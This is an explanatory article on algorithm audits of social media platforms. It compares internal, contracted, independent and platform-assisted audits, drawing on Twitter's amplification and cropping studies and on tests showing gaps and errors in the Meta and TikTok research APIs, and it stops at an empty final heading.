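# Algorithm Audits Carried Out with the Platform's Help: Research APIs, Platform-Run Studies and the Dispute over Auditor Independence

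## What an algorithm audit is, and who can carry one out

An algorithm audit is a structured test of an automated system's behaviour against stated criteria. The auditor reports the findings to the company, a regulator, a court or the public. The system may rank posts in a social media feed, pick the users who see a job advertisement, screen applicants or score defendants. Some auditors work for the company that runs the system, and others work without its help or knowledge. In an intermediate kind of audit, outsiders ask the questions and the company supplies the data, code or tools for answering them. Auditors disagree about how far to trust the results.

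*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as a comparison of how a system performs with how someone expects it to perform, made as part of a wider process of holding its owner to account. The paper uses this definition to distinguish audits of Twitter from research on Twitter, which was for years the most studied platform because its data interface was open. Counting hashtags is research, for example, while checking whether a feed treats two parties' posts alike, as its owner has promised, is an audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) defines the term in much the same way, and warns that without common standards it is hard for anyone to verify a company's claim that its product has passed an audit.

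### From housing tests to platforms

Algorithm audits come from social science rather than accountancy. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Later researchers tested employers the same way, sending them equivalent résumés under the name Emily or Lakisha and comparing the replies. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, a consistent difference in the replies points to the name. The test works only if the employers do not know about it. This breaks the usual rule of informed consent, but scholars have accepted it because the evidence is so important.

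In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed using the audit method on internet platforms. The housing studies had estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an audit of a search engine with most of a country's traffic targets one named company with a legal department. Sandvig and colleagues therefore wrote that algorithm audits "must have an inherently oppositional character", and they expected organised resistance, above all from companies with something to hide.

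They even left out of their list any design that relied on questioning the platform, because a platform that was breaking the law would be unlikely to admit it. But they also briefly acknowledged that a "virtuous" provider might agree to an independent test for public relations or to build trust. In these two remarks, they anticipated most of the later dispute over company-assisted audits.

### How outsiders look in

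Sandvig and colleagues described five designs. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, review the ways of collecting data that researchers have used since. Together they give the outside auditor's usual tools:

- Code review: the auditor reads the source code, where a company has disclosed it or a regulator has forced it to.
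- Scraping: a script loads web pages and saves what they show, often in breach of the platform's terms of service.
- Fake accounts, or "sock puppets": programs pose as users who differ in one chosen respect, and record what the platform shows each of them.
- Carrier puppets: the auditor places real content, such as an advertisement, and watches where it goes, at the risk of affecting real users.
- Data donation: volunteers install a browser extension, or request their own records under European privacy law, and pass the data on.
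- Crowdsourced testing: many hired or volunteer users carry out set tasks, such as a fixed list of searches, and save the results.
- Surveys and interviews: users describe what they saw, as well as they remember it.
- API queries: the auditor requests data through an application programming interface, a channel for software that the company builds and whose contents the company decides.

Reading the code, seemingly the most direct of these methods, often reveals less than expected. Sandvig and colleagues pointed out that no line of a real program will explicitly spell out illegal discrimination, and that much bad behaviour appears only when the code runs on particular data. When the discussion site Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed publicly about what that part did. Code reviews also remain rare. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), itself an outside review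 with access to only part of the codebase, observes that the vast majority of empirical audits infer behaviour from outputs, and so reveal more about effects than about mechanisms.

Auditors have practical reasons to ask a platform for help. Inferring a cause from outputs can take years. Suppose fewer women than men see an advertisement for an engineering job. The platform's ranking model may be responsible, but so may rival advertisers who bid more for women's attention, or a difference in when men and women log on. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) traces the work on this problem. A 2013 study gave the first evidence of biased delivery, and a 2019 study attributed such bias to the platform's algorithm, but researchers did not control for job qualifications, the explanation that the law would excuse, until 2021. Outsiders also have to guess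 at attributes that platforms do not report, such as race, and pay for the advertisements they test with.

### First, second and third parties

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. First-party audits are done by the company's internal team, second-party audits by a contractor, and third-party audits by an independent researcher or organisation with no contractual relationship to the company.

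Each type of auditor has a known weakness. Internal teams see the most and are best placed to get a fault fixed, but companies seldom publish what those teams find. Amazon is a partial exception. It made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Contractors also get inside access, but on the client's terms. When the consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of keeping the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Hartmann and colleagues call this danger "audit washing", the use of a weak or narrow audit to claim more assurance than it gives.

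Third parties have done the most to bring algorithmic harm to public attention. The newsroom ProPublica showed that a commercial score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. But outsiders can usually test a system only once it is in use, and only from its visible effects. The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide*, a manual for outside audits, acknowledges that they do not aim to assess the whole system conclusively.

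The auditor's position greatly changes the study. In an invented example, a social network's feed seems to show people more of the Orange Party than of the Blue Party in the weeks before an election.

The network's own analysts could settle most of this in two weeks. They would switch a random tenth of users to a chronological feed, count how often each group saw posts from each party, and trace any gap to a signal in the ranking model. Management would then decide whether to share the findings outside the company.

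A consultancy under contract might receive the code and a month of logs, and agree to check only whether the model takes party membership as an input. The consultancy could correctly report that it does not, yet never examine the more likely explanation, which is that the model promotes posts that draw angry replies and Orange posts draw more of them.

A university team with no ties to the network would open two hundred accounts, have half follow Orange politicians and half follow Blue ones, scroll them all on the same schedule, and count what each group was shown. The team could publish whenever it liked, but it could say little about what caused any difference between the groups, and the network might close the accounts halfway through.

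### Arrangements that fit none of the three

If the same university team uses a research API, it may have accepted terms of use, but nobody has hired it to audit anything, so it is a third party by the contractual test. It still depends on the company for all its data. If the API returns the total views of each post and nothing about the viewers, the team cannot learn whether Orange posts were reaching Blue voters, which may be what it most wanted to know.

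The outside team could also design the date-order experiment itself and have the network's engineers run it on real users and hand back the results. Neither "first-party audit" nor "third-party audit" fully describes this arrangement, because each term leaves out the other side's part in the work.

Researchers use several names for audits done with the platform's help. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe their review of the hiring firm pymetrics, done with the firm's consent and using its code. They call it a "cooperative audit" because they had privileged access but were not employees. Imana and colleagues use "platform-supported" for an audit in which the platform builds a special interface that lets auditors query the algorithm without seeing its code. Wilson's web page, *Algorithm Audits*, contrasts collaborative audits with "permissionless"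 ones. Eticas Foundation classifies all collaborative auditing as "internal", even when the auditors are independent of the developer, and treats "internal" as another name for "second-party".

The labels "first party", "second party" and "third party" are also used inconsistently. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) call an outside firm that a company pays to examine it a second party. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) treats work by a consultant acting on the company's behalf and under its control as first-party, and uses "second party" for someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser or a consumer group. Raji also co-wrote *Outsider Oversight* with Xu and colleagues in 2022. It gives as an example of a third-party audit the human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, for which Facebook itself engaged a non-profit organisation. It adds that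 the work of journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing, though Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini present ProPublica as a model third party.

"Hybrid audit" is therefore only a working label for an audit in which outsiders set the questions or methods while the company controls the access, data or execution. The label overlaps with the division into first-, second- and third-party audits. For example, the pymetrics review, which Costanza-Chock et al. class as second-party, is also a hybrid audit.

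### Five questions about control

Given the confusion over the label "audit", Raji and colleagues sensibly conclude that it matters less than how an audit's scope is set, who selects and pays the auditor, what access the auditor has, and what happens to the report. Five questions cover most of the dispute over hybrid audits.

It matters who chooses the question an audit answers, because an auditor can do flawless work on a question that isn't the main concern. Raji and colleagues note that critics have faulted Twitter, Facebook and HireVue for concentrating on fairness problems that are easy to measure while neglecting privacy, misinformation or whether the product works.

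Who holds the data? Whoever does can decide which fields exist, how coarse the totals are and how long access lasts.

Who runs the analysis? A researcher who receives only a finished result cannot try a different definition, or look into an odd number.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports that in most so-called third-party algorithm audits today, the company being audited pays. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes how to audit the leading AI developers, recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving between industry and audit jobs. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

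Audits differ in who can delay or block publication. A short delay for repairs is ordinary practice in computer security. But if the company can veto publication, readers will see only the audits it accepted, and they can't know how many it blocked.

In the case of the Orange and Blue parties the answers might run as follows.

| Arrangement | Chooses the question | Holds the data | Runs the analysis | Pays | Can delay or block publication |
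|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own analysts | Network | Network | Network | Network | Network |
| Consultancy under contract | Both, by negotiation | Network | Consultancy | Network | Network, unless the contract rules it out |
| University with fake accounts | University | University | University | University or its funder | Nobody at the network |
| University with a research API | University, within the fields on offer | Network | University | University or its funder | Depends on the terms of access |
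| University's design, run by the network | University, with the network's consent | Network | Network, or both | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

Most of the "depends" entries are in the two hybrid rows. Two studies described as collaborations can differ on the points that determine whether a reader should believe them.

### Independence, impartiality and the accuracy of the evidence

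Arguments about hybrid audits tend to confuse independence with impartiality. Independence concerns the auditor's position, and the ISO/IEC standard defines it as freedom from another party's control or authority. Impartiality concerns how the auditor judges, which the standard defines as "objectivity with regard to the outcome". The standard did not have separate entries for the two words until its 2020 edition.

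Independence and impartiality do not always go together. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), a draft revision, calls independence the basis of an audit's impartiality, but asks for independence only "wherever practicable" and for freedom from bias in all cases. A company's own auditor can be fair despite never being fully independent, while an outsider with no ties to the company can be unfair. For example, Sandvig and colleagues mention a long-standing complaint against in-person discrimination tests, that researchers who expect to find discrimination may subtly produce it. ISO/IEC count freedom from conflicts of interest as part of objectivity, so a fee from the company weakens the auditor's independence and gives readers a reason to doubt the auditor's impartiality, though it does not prove bias.

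An independent and careful auditor can still be given inaccurate evidence. Suppose the network gives the university team a log that omits every post its moderators later removed, and that they removed more Orange posts than Blue. The team's count of what users saw will be wrong. The omission could be an honest mistake, such as an engineer exporting the wrong table.

Careful auditors who work with a company's material say openly that they are taking something on trust. Wilson and colleagues assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith and had given them the code and data it really used, though they also watched a live demonstration as a check. Imana and colleagues assume that the platform will run its real algorithm for the auditor and report the scores truthfully. For this reason, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades the auditor's independence and the evidence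 on separate scales, and argues that even full access to a system's internals is not enough when nobody has attested that the material is genuine.

The university team with its fake accounts, by contrast, collected every observation itself, so it doesn't have to trust the network to supply accurate data. But its two hundred scripted accounts may scroll, pause and click very differently from the people whose feeds the team wants to describe.

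## Audits a company runs on itself

An audit by a company's own staff is the baseline for judging hybrid audits, because the staff already have the access that outsiders must negotiate. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for such audits called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The team, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed from aircraft and medical-device makers, who keep records that let a reviewer trace a fault back to the decision behind it.

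The audit takes place before launch and measures the product against principles the company has already declared. Raji and colleagues illustrate it with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool for screening reports of child abuse.

### The five stages of SMACTR

In the scoping stage, the auditors work out what the product is for and whom it might harm, and barely examine the system. They need the product team's requirements document and a statement of the principles the product should meet. They use these to write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. An outsider seldom sees a requirements document, and may not know the product exists until it is on sale.

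Mapping means finding out who built what. The auditors interview engineers, read the history of the design and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail so that the worst can be tested first. For the photo booth, the list would include the detector missing some customers' smiles, such as those of some autistic people. The interviews are probably the hardest part for an outsider to replace, because an engineer may have made a value judgment, such as whether the child abuse tool should risk missing a child in danger or risk flagging a safe family, without writing down why.

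The auditors then collect the documents that the product team should have produced during development, called "artifacts". These include datasheets, which describe how a team gathered its training data, and model cards, which describe a model's intended use and how well it works for different groups. If a document is missing, an internal auditor can sometimes order the product team to write it. For the photo booth, the datasheet shows that 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, which suggests checking for errors on older faces.

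Internal auditors can test a model before its release and look for the failures its engineers already fear. They try inputs chosen to break the system, then grade each risk by its likelihood and severity. Outsiders can do some of this testing too, once the system is in use.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the declared principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The photo booth might need more varied training data, or a screen that asks for permission before the camera starts. The company might cancel the child abuse tool. Outside auditors can recommend repairs or cancellation, but they don't control the engineers' schedule.

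Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited X's published code from outside and found thirteen points where the code depended on something X had not released. They describe this list as what mapping and artifact collection produce when the auditor can't question engineers or see undisclosed settings.

Even with more access, auditors using SMACTR would judge products against the company's own principles, so they could not find fault with the principles themselves. The procedure also does not specify which products the company should audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they examine, and warn that audits could become "simply acts of reputation management". Their safeguard is a fixed, documented process. Both clients in the paper are invented, so it offers no evidence of how well this process works when the auditors' findings threaten a launch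 date.

### Twitter's study of political amplification

When Twitter introduced a ranked home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. A further 4% received the ranked timeline and served as the comparison group. Each account stayed in its group permanently. Twitter used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking.

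*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) uses the same experiment to examine whether ranking favoured some politicians over others. According to The Conversation, 46,470,596 accounts had the ranked timeline and 11,617,373 did not. Many of these accounts were dormant or automated, but the smaller group included nearly 2 million that were active daily.

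The study defined amplification by comparing how far the same posts reached in each group:

amplification = (share of the ranked group that saw at least one of the posts ÷ share of the chronological group that did) − 1

If 3% of users with ranked feeds and 2% of users with chronological feeds saw a party's posts, the amplification was 50%. A post counted as seen once half of it had stayed on the screen for half a second.

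The researchers applied this measure to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2020. Ranking amplified all the major parties. In every country except Germany, it amplified the main party of the right significantly more than the main party of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%. In Britain the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that social media favors the extremes.

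But when the researchers looked at politicians one by one, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can hold because a party's amplification also depends on how much its members' audiences overlap. Suppose two members of a party each reach the same 100 people on the chronological timeline, and ranking brings each of them 50 more, so each member's amplification is 50%. If the extra 50 are the same people for both, the party's amplification is also 50%. If they are different people, the party reaches 200 and its amplification is 100%. A reader who hears only that "the algorithm favours the right" might wrongly conclude that a typical right-wing politician gets a bigger boost.

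The researchers could not determine why the parties differed. People on the chronological timeline still saw posts that users of the ranked timeline had reposted, so the experiment never fully isolated the effect of ranking. The researchers thought this probably made their figures too low. Twitter had also kept changing the ranking, partly in response to the experiment. Most importantly, the ranking models predicted whether a user would like, repost or reply to a post, so the gap could have come from the models' design or from the user behaviour they were trained to predict. Twitter said in its announcement that it had identified what was happening, and that finding out why was "a significantly more difficult question".

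*Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, suggested that Twitter's algorithm might have favored conservative politicians because it was built to predict engagement and their tweets drew more hostile replies. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), by Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, examined US users' feeds from February 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. Right-leaning accounts again gained more from ranking, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the accounts' verification status, how agitating their posts were and whether Musk had replied to or reposted them. These are correlations from a later version of the algorithm, so they can't settle what happened in 2020. Twitter's engineers had the means to test the hostile-reply theory directly, by giving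 predicted replies less weight for a random set of users.

Two of the Twitter study's six authors held university posts. Ferenc Huszár was affiliated with both Twitter and the University of Cambridge, and Moritz Hardt of the University of California, Berkeley, worked on the study as a paid consultant to Twitter. Neither man was independent of the company, though Efstratiou and colleagues describe the study as a collaboration with academics. Other researchers could request aggregated data to reproduce the main findings. Twitter withheld the raw records to protect users' privacy, so outsiders could not check how it had aggregated them.

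### Image cropping and the bias bounty

Twitter's other well-known audit began with user complaints. In September 2020 one user posted a picture of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, and the automatic preview cropped Obama out, as AlgorithmWatch recounts in *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022). The cropping model estimated which point in an image people would look at first and centred the preview there.

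In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, tested the company's cropping model on photographs of celebrities. They joined two pictures side by side, one from each of two groups, and recorded which person the model chose. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. The model favoured women over men and, less strongly, white people over Black people. It chose a white woman over a Black man 63.5% of the time.

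An earlier test by a Twitter user, with 92 pairs of faces, had found a preference for Black faces. Yee and colleagues tentatively suggested that the results conflicted because the model favoured contrast. The user's pictures had plain white backgrounds, while most of the celebrity photographs had dark ones. They added that this did not excuse the disparity. They also argued that equal cropping rates would not solve the problem, because a model cannot understand what a picture means to the person posting it, and they recommended dropping the automatic crop.

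By May 2021 Twitter had launched uncropped previews for all users. The audit was only part of the reason, since the company had promised in October 2020, months before the paper appeared, to rely less on the model.

After Yee and colleagues published their code, Twitter invited outsiders to find harms its staff had missed. Twitter (2021) called this the industry's first "algorithmic bias bounty", modelled on the rewards companies pay people for reporting security flaws. Entrants had from July 30 to August 6 to examine the model and submit their own assessments. The prizes totalled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

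The entries went well beyond race and gender. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, showed that the model scored a face higher after a beauty filter made it slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned. Another team found that the model cropped out elderly and disabled people, as Engadget reported in *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*. Twitter's staff had been competent and candid, but had tested only for the harms they thought of. In a later post, republished in part by Predictive Analytics World, Twitter wrote that "we can't solve these challenges alone".

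The bounty was already a kind of hybrid audit. Twitter chose the algorithm and set the scoring rules, while the entrants chose which harms to look for and ran their own tests. But Twitter risked little by opening this model to outsiders. Unlike the home timeline, the model was already being retired and could be released without exposing anyone's reading habits.

### What companies keep to themselves

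Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* gave Twitter credit for volunteering its findings, but outsiders still don't know what else the company found. A company that runs twenty audits and publishes the two least embarrassing can report both accurately and still mislead the public about its products. The amplification study was also less awkward for Twitter than it might seem, because American conservatives had long accused the company of silencing them.

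Amazon did not disclose its findings about the hiring tool it abandoned voluntarily, and the public learned of them from a Reuters report. The audit arguably worked, because Amazon acted on the result. But other firms building similar tools could not learn from the failure until the report appeared.

Facebook's internal research became public on a much larger scale in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave the *Wall Street Journal* a large collection of company documents. The documents included findings that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, and warnings from staff that a 2018 change to the news feed was rewarding outrage. Facebook said the newspaper had misrepresented the research. Leaks are a poor substitute for publication partly because readers see only what the leaker could copy and a journalist chose to print, and can't easily tell whether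 the rest would change their conclusions.

A leak can reveal something that outside testing would miss. AlgorithmWatch describes a *Wall Street Journal* experiment in which TikTok quickly showed automated accounts more and more of whatever they lingered on. According to internal documents obtained by *Der Spiegel*, the app also deliberately held back some videos that users would have liked, because a little frustration made it more addictive. AlgorithmWatch concludes that companies often carry out the best audits, but that few are credible enough for others to take the results seriously.

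Management can also close the team that does the auditing. In 2022 *Who Audits the Auditors?* listed Facebook's Responsible AI team and Twitter's ethics team, known as META, among the internal groups doing this work. Business Insider reported that staff on the Twitter team, fearing for their jobs, rushed to publish their studies before Musk took over. Twitter dismissed the entire team in November 2022, according to VentureBeat, about a year after announcing the amplification results. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had disbanded a separate Responsible Innovation team that September, Fortune (2022) reported. According to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), Meta split up the Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI, though they were to keep supporting responsible development across the company.

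### Who controls an internal audit

In an internal audit, the company is the answer to all five questions about control. Public complaints can still force it to investigate a particular issue, as complaints about image cropping did.

A company can run experiments on its live system that outsiders can't match. In an independent experiment on X in 2023, described by Bocconi University, researchers recruited nearly 5,000 users and randomly assigned them to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. They found that the ranked feed moved political attitudes in a conservative direction. Outsiders can therefore establish cause and effect without the platform's help, but these researchers had to pay their participants and could compare only the two feeds that X already offered to everyone. Twitter's own experiment covered more than 50 million accounts and had run for four years by the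 time of the amplification study. Its engineers could also have varied any single part of the ranking. Outside academics have been able to do that only when a platform agreed to run the experiment, as Meta did for the 2020 election studies on Facebook and Instagram.

The company can also fix the problems it finds. Once Twitter's managers decided against automatic cropping, they could change the previews for every user, whereas the person who posted the Obama picture could only complain.

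## Research APIs and data libraries supplied by platforms

A research API gives outsiders a small part of the data that a company's own staff can see. Approved researchers send it a query, such as one for every public post that mentions an election, and get back the matching posts with counts of their views, likes and comments. The two main examples are the Meta Content Library, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and the TikTok Research API. Both date from 2023, when the European Union's Digital Services Act began to require the largest platforms to give researchers access to public data.

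### One request from start to finish

Suppose the university team studying the Orange and Blue parties wants to know which party's Facebook posts drew more views before an election. The lead researcher applies through Meta's online portal. The team must belong to a university or to a non-profit body that does scientific or public-interest research. An outside body, the French Secure Data Access Center, reviews the application. Meta's *Get access* allows two to three weeks for this review and another two to three for Meta's own processing.

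The team must also accept Meta's (2025) contract for its research tools. The team may use the tools only for a purpose that Meta has authorised "in its sole discretion", so the outside reviewer's decision is not final. The team may not combine Meta's data with other data without permission, or use the tools "for benchmarking purposes". The contract does not define benchmarking, and a strict reading might prohibit testing whether the library is complete. Meta does not guarantee that the data are accurate, and it can end the agreement at any time without giving a reason.

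Once approved, the team can search more than 100 data fields. Meta's *Frequently asked questions* limits each researcher to 500,000 records in any seven days. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) also reports a cap of 1,000 queries a week and a separate cap of 500,000 comments a week. The ten most discussed posts in its sample had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each, so collecting the comments on one popular post could take several weeks.

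Meta counts a view each time a whole post is on a screen for at least a quarter of a second, including repeat appearances to the same person, so a thousand views could mean a thousand people or a hundred people who each scrolled past the post ten times. The counts can also be up to 17 days old, which makes it hard to follow the last two weeks of a campaign.

The team does its analysis in a "clean room", a locked workspace reached through a web browser. It can bring in code but no data, so it can't load the feeds its own fake accounts recorded and compare them with the library's posts. It also can't download the posts it retrieves through the API. The library's separate search page allows downloads, but only of a subset. Meta wipes the workspace on the first of each month, and the team has to use its query quota to fetch the same posts again.

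Researchers can use a clean room at the University of Michigan, run by the data archive SOMAR, instead of Meta's own. Since March 2026 SOMAR has charged $371 a month, plus $1,000 to set up a new user. Axel Bruns, a media scholar who has worked in both, writes in *Coming to Terms with the Meta Content Library and Its Limitations* (2026) that logging in at Michigan means going through a private network connection, a remote Windows desktop and then a remote Linux desktop to reach the notebook that connects to the data. He finds Meta's clean room much easier to use, apart from the monthly deletion.

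Researchers can take tables, graphs and code out of the clean room, but not the posts themselves. Staff at Michigan check each output for anything that might identify a person, and SOMAR's *FAQ* asks for ten business days' notice before a deadline. Meta asks only to be told when a paper comes out and does not ask to see the manuscript.

TikTok places fewer limits on where researchers analyze data but more on publication. TikTok's *Research Tools* tells applicants to disclose their funding, provide evidence of an ethics review and expect an answer within about four weeks. Approved university researchers can make 1,000 requests a day for up to 100,000 records and keep the results on their own machines. At least every 30 days, they must refresh the data and delete whatever the API no longer returns. *The TikTok API*, a guide from UCSB's DREAM Lab, adds that researchers must give TikTok a copy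 of their work at least 30 days before publication. The guide describes this as a courtesy, so TikTok cannot veto publication but has a month to prepare a reply.

TikTok gives non-profit groups outside universities access to its Virtual Compute Environment, which is more restrictive than its ordinary research API. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) explain in *TikTok's Research API* that TikTok can monitor all research done there, and that its employees check larger queries by hand before releasing the results. One research institute applied for the ordinary API and, after a long dispute, got this environment instead. According to KInIT's *When Research APIs Close the Door*, the login details then did not work.

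X, formerly Twitter, no longer offers free academic access, so researchers must pay commercial rates or apply for the access that European law requires. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. In 2026 NetLab UFRJ, a research group in Rio de Janeiro, found that X's advertising archive in the EU formally existed but produced no results. YouTube's researcher programme gives approved academics a larger quota on its ordinary data API, which covers public information about videos, channels and comments. Tech Policy Press' *Comparing Platform Research API Requirements* notes that YouTube, like TikTok, wants researchers to give notice before they publish.

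### Why posts and counts do not reveal the ranking

Suppose the library shows that the average Orange post drew 30,000 views and the average Blue post 20,000. The team can't tell whether Facebook's ranking favoured Orange, because it doesn't know how many views the posts would have drawn without the ranking. If a chronological feed would have produced the same averages, the ranking made no difference. If it would have given both parties 20,000, the ranking raised Orange's average by half. If it would have given Orange 40,000 and Blue 20,000, the ranking cut Orange's average by a quarter, even though Orange posts still drew more views than Blue posts.

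Twitter's staff could supply the missing number because they had kept a group of users on the chronological feed. A research API provides neither such a group nor most of the other records needed to audit ranking.

| To find out | An auditor needs | A research API supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Orange posts reached Blue voters | A log of which users saw which posts | Total views per post |
| Why one post appeared above another | The model's scores, and the posts that lost out | Neither |
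| What the ranking changed | Results from users with and without it | No experimental results |
| Whether the platform held a post back | Internal flags and moderation records | Few or none |

*WhichTok?*, a 2026 comparison of TikTok data tools, points out that TikTok's API works independently of user accounts, so a researcher can retrieve a video but not the feed in which someone saw it. TikTok supplies lists of the accounts a user follows and the videos they have liked, but these omit videos the user saw and ignored.

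Some of the missing records do reach users' devices. Bekavac and Mayer examined the data Instagram sends to a browser along with a post, and found fields whose names suggest fact-checking labels, detection of AI-generated images and limits on sharing. The platforms don't document these fields, so Bekavac and Mayer had to guess their meaning from the names. Neither Meta nor TikTok passes such fields on to researchers.

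Researchers can still infer something about ranking if they have enough posts and a known policy change. In February 2021 Meta announced that it would show people less political content, and in January 2025 it reversed the policy. *Meta's Political Content Reduction Policy and Italian Parliamentarians' Facebook Visibility* (Giglietto, 2026) draws on more than 2.5 million Facebook posts from those years by Italian politicians and extremist accounts, collected through the library. Giglietto looked for dates when visibility shifted abruptly, then checked whether the visibility of other groups of accounts had shifted in the same direction.

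The drop in visibility in Italy began in September 2021, about ten months before the global rollout that Meta had announced for July 2022, according to Giglietto's notes on the study, *A Pretty Blunt Approach*. Extremist accounts gained ground on the others because they made up for lower visibility by posting more. Content data can probably establish little more than this. The politicians' own behaviour is unlikely to explain a sudden fall across several groups, but another change to Facebook in the same month could. Meta's staff could settle the date by checking when they switched the policy on for Italy.

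### How accurate the data are

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had already exposed the most serious known fault in data that a platform gave to academics. Through Social Science One, a partnership with university researchers, Facebook had released totals of how many people viewed, clicked and shared particular links. In August 2021 the company separately published a report on the most widely viewed posts in the United States. Giglietto compared the two and found their numbers did not match.

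That September, the New York Times reported that Facebook had left about half of its US users out of the dataset, including only those whose activity on political pages made their leanings clear. A study based on these data would therefore tend to overstate how political Americans on Facebook were. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. Researchers would have struggled to find the fault from the dataset alone, because it held totals rather than records of individual users, and Facebook had added random noise to protect privacy. Giglietto found it because Facebook had released a second set of figures that partly overlapped with the first.

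Researchers have also tested TikTok's API by comparing its data with what the site or app displays. For *Beyond the margin of error* (2025), by Pearson, Silver and colleagues, two teams with separate accounts ran this comparison, one on videos about tobacco and the other on videos about elections. In data collected before July 2024, the API's view counts were regularly several orders of magnitude too low. A video with a million views could appear to have ten thousand or fewer. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues write that TikTok seemed to fix the problem in September 2024, by which time it had probably damaged many studies.

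In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, TikTok attributes low figures to its use of archived data and warns that view counts can take up to ten days to update.

Entrena-Serrano and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit AI Forensics, tested TikTok's API for missing videos, using about 260,000 videos from viewing histories donated by TikTok users. The API at first returned nothing for 70,239 of them, without explanation. The team loaded the web pages of these videos and found that more than a third were deleted or private. When it requested the rest again, it found that a single deleted video in a batch of 100 could cause the API to drop public videos from the same batch. After further attempts, about one in eight of the original 260,000 remained public on TikTok but unavailable through the API.

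TikTok's rules, such as a ban on videos from Canadian accounts, explained some of the gaps. But the API also withheld nearly 10,000 advertisements and some of TikTok's own videos, including one with more than 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to a proposed US ban. The team found no explanation for about a fifth of the 70,239. It sent TikTok the report before publication, but TikTok had given no public explanation by the time the report came out.

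In *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias*, Bai and Gu (2026) compared figures from the API with figures collected by hand for British and American comedians. The API gave lower view counts on average (3.69 million against 3.90 million) but more comments and about twice as many shares. They collected the manual figures in 2023 and the API figures in April 2024, so the extra comments and shares may have accumulated in between. The delay can't explain the lower view counts, because views should also have risen. An API can also return far more videos than a manual search. For one comedian it returned 2,346, where the manual search had found 449.

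Bekavac and Mayer ran the broadest test, and the only one of these to cover the Meta Content Library. They set up two fake accounts that followed politics, using one to browse Instagram's Explore feed before the 2024 US election and the other to browse TikTok's For You feed before the 2025 German election. They recorded more than 4,000 posts in total. Through the research tools, they could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

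The Instagram figure is out of date. Almost all of the loss came from a rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 1,000 and then, in November 2025, to 100. At 100, the rule would exclude only 2.5% of the posts in the sample. A single setting chosen by the company can thus greatly affect what researchers see.

Many of the posts missing from TikTok's API may no longer have been online. By early March 2025, 23% of the recorded posts had disappeared from the platform, close to the 25% missing from the API. Only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. An auditor who requests last month's political videos from the API therefore gets only those still online. If TikTok's moderators had removed false claims about the election after a million people saw them, those claims would be missing from the auditor's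 count.

Bekavac and Mayer also report that researchers could see only 17% of TikTok's metadata and 42% of Instagram's. These figures deserve less weight because the Instagram number comes from a single post, for which the API supplied 100 of the 236 fields sent to the browser, and the TikTok number comes from another team's comparison in 2023. Many of the missing fields may also be of no use to anyone outside the company.

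Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* describes server errors that blocked requests for certain dates, mostly in 2021 and 2022. The failed requests still counted against the daily quota, but researchers could easily tell that they had received nothing. A view count that is wrong by a factor of a hundred is harder to notice because it looks like any other number.

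### Access that the company can withdraw

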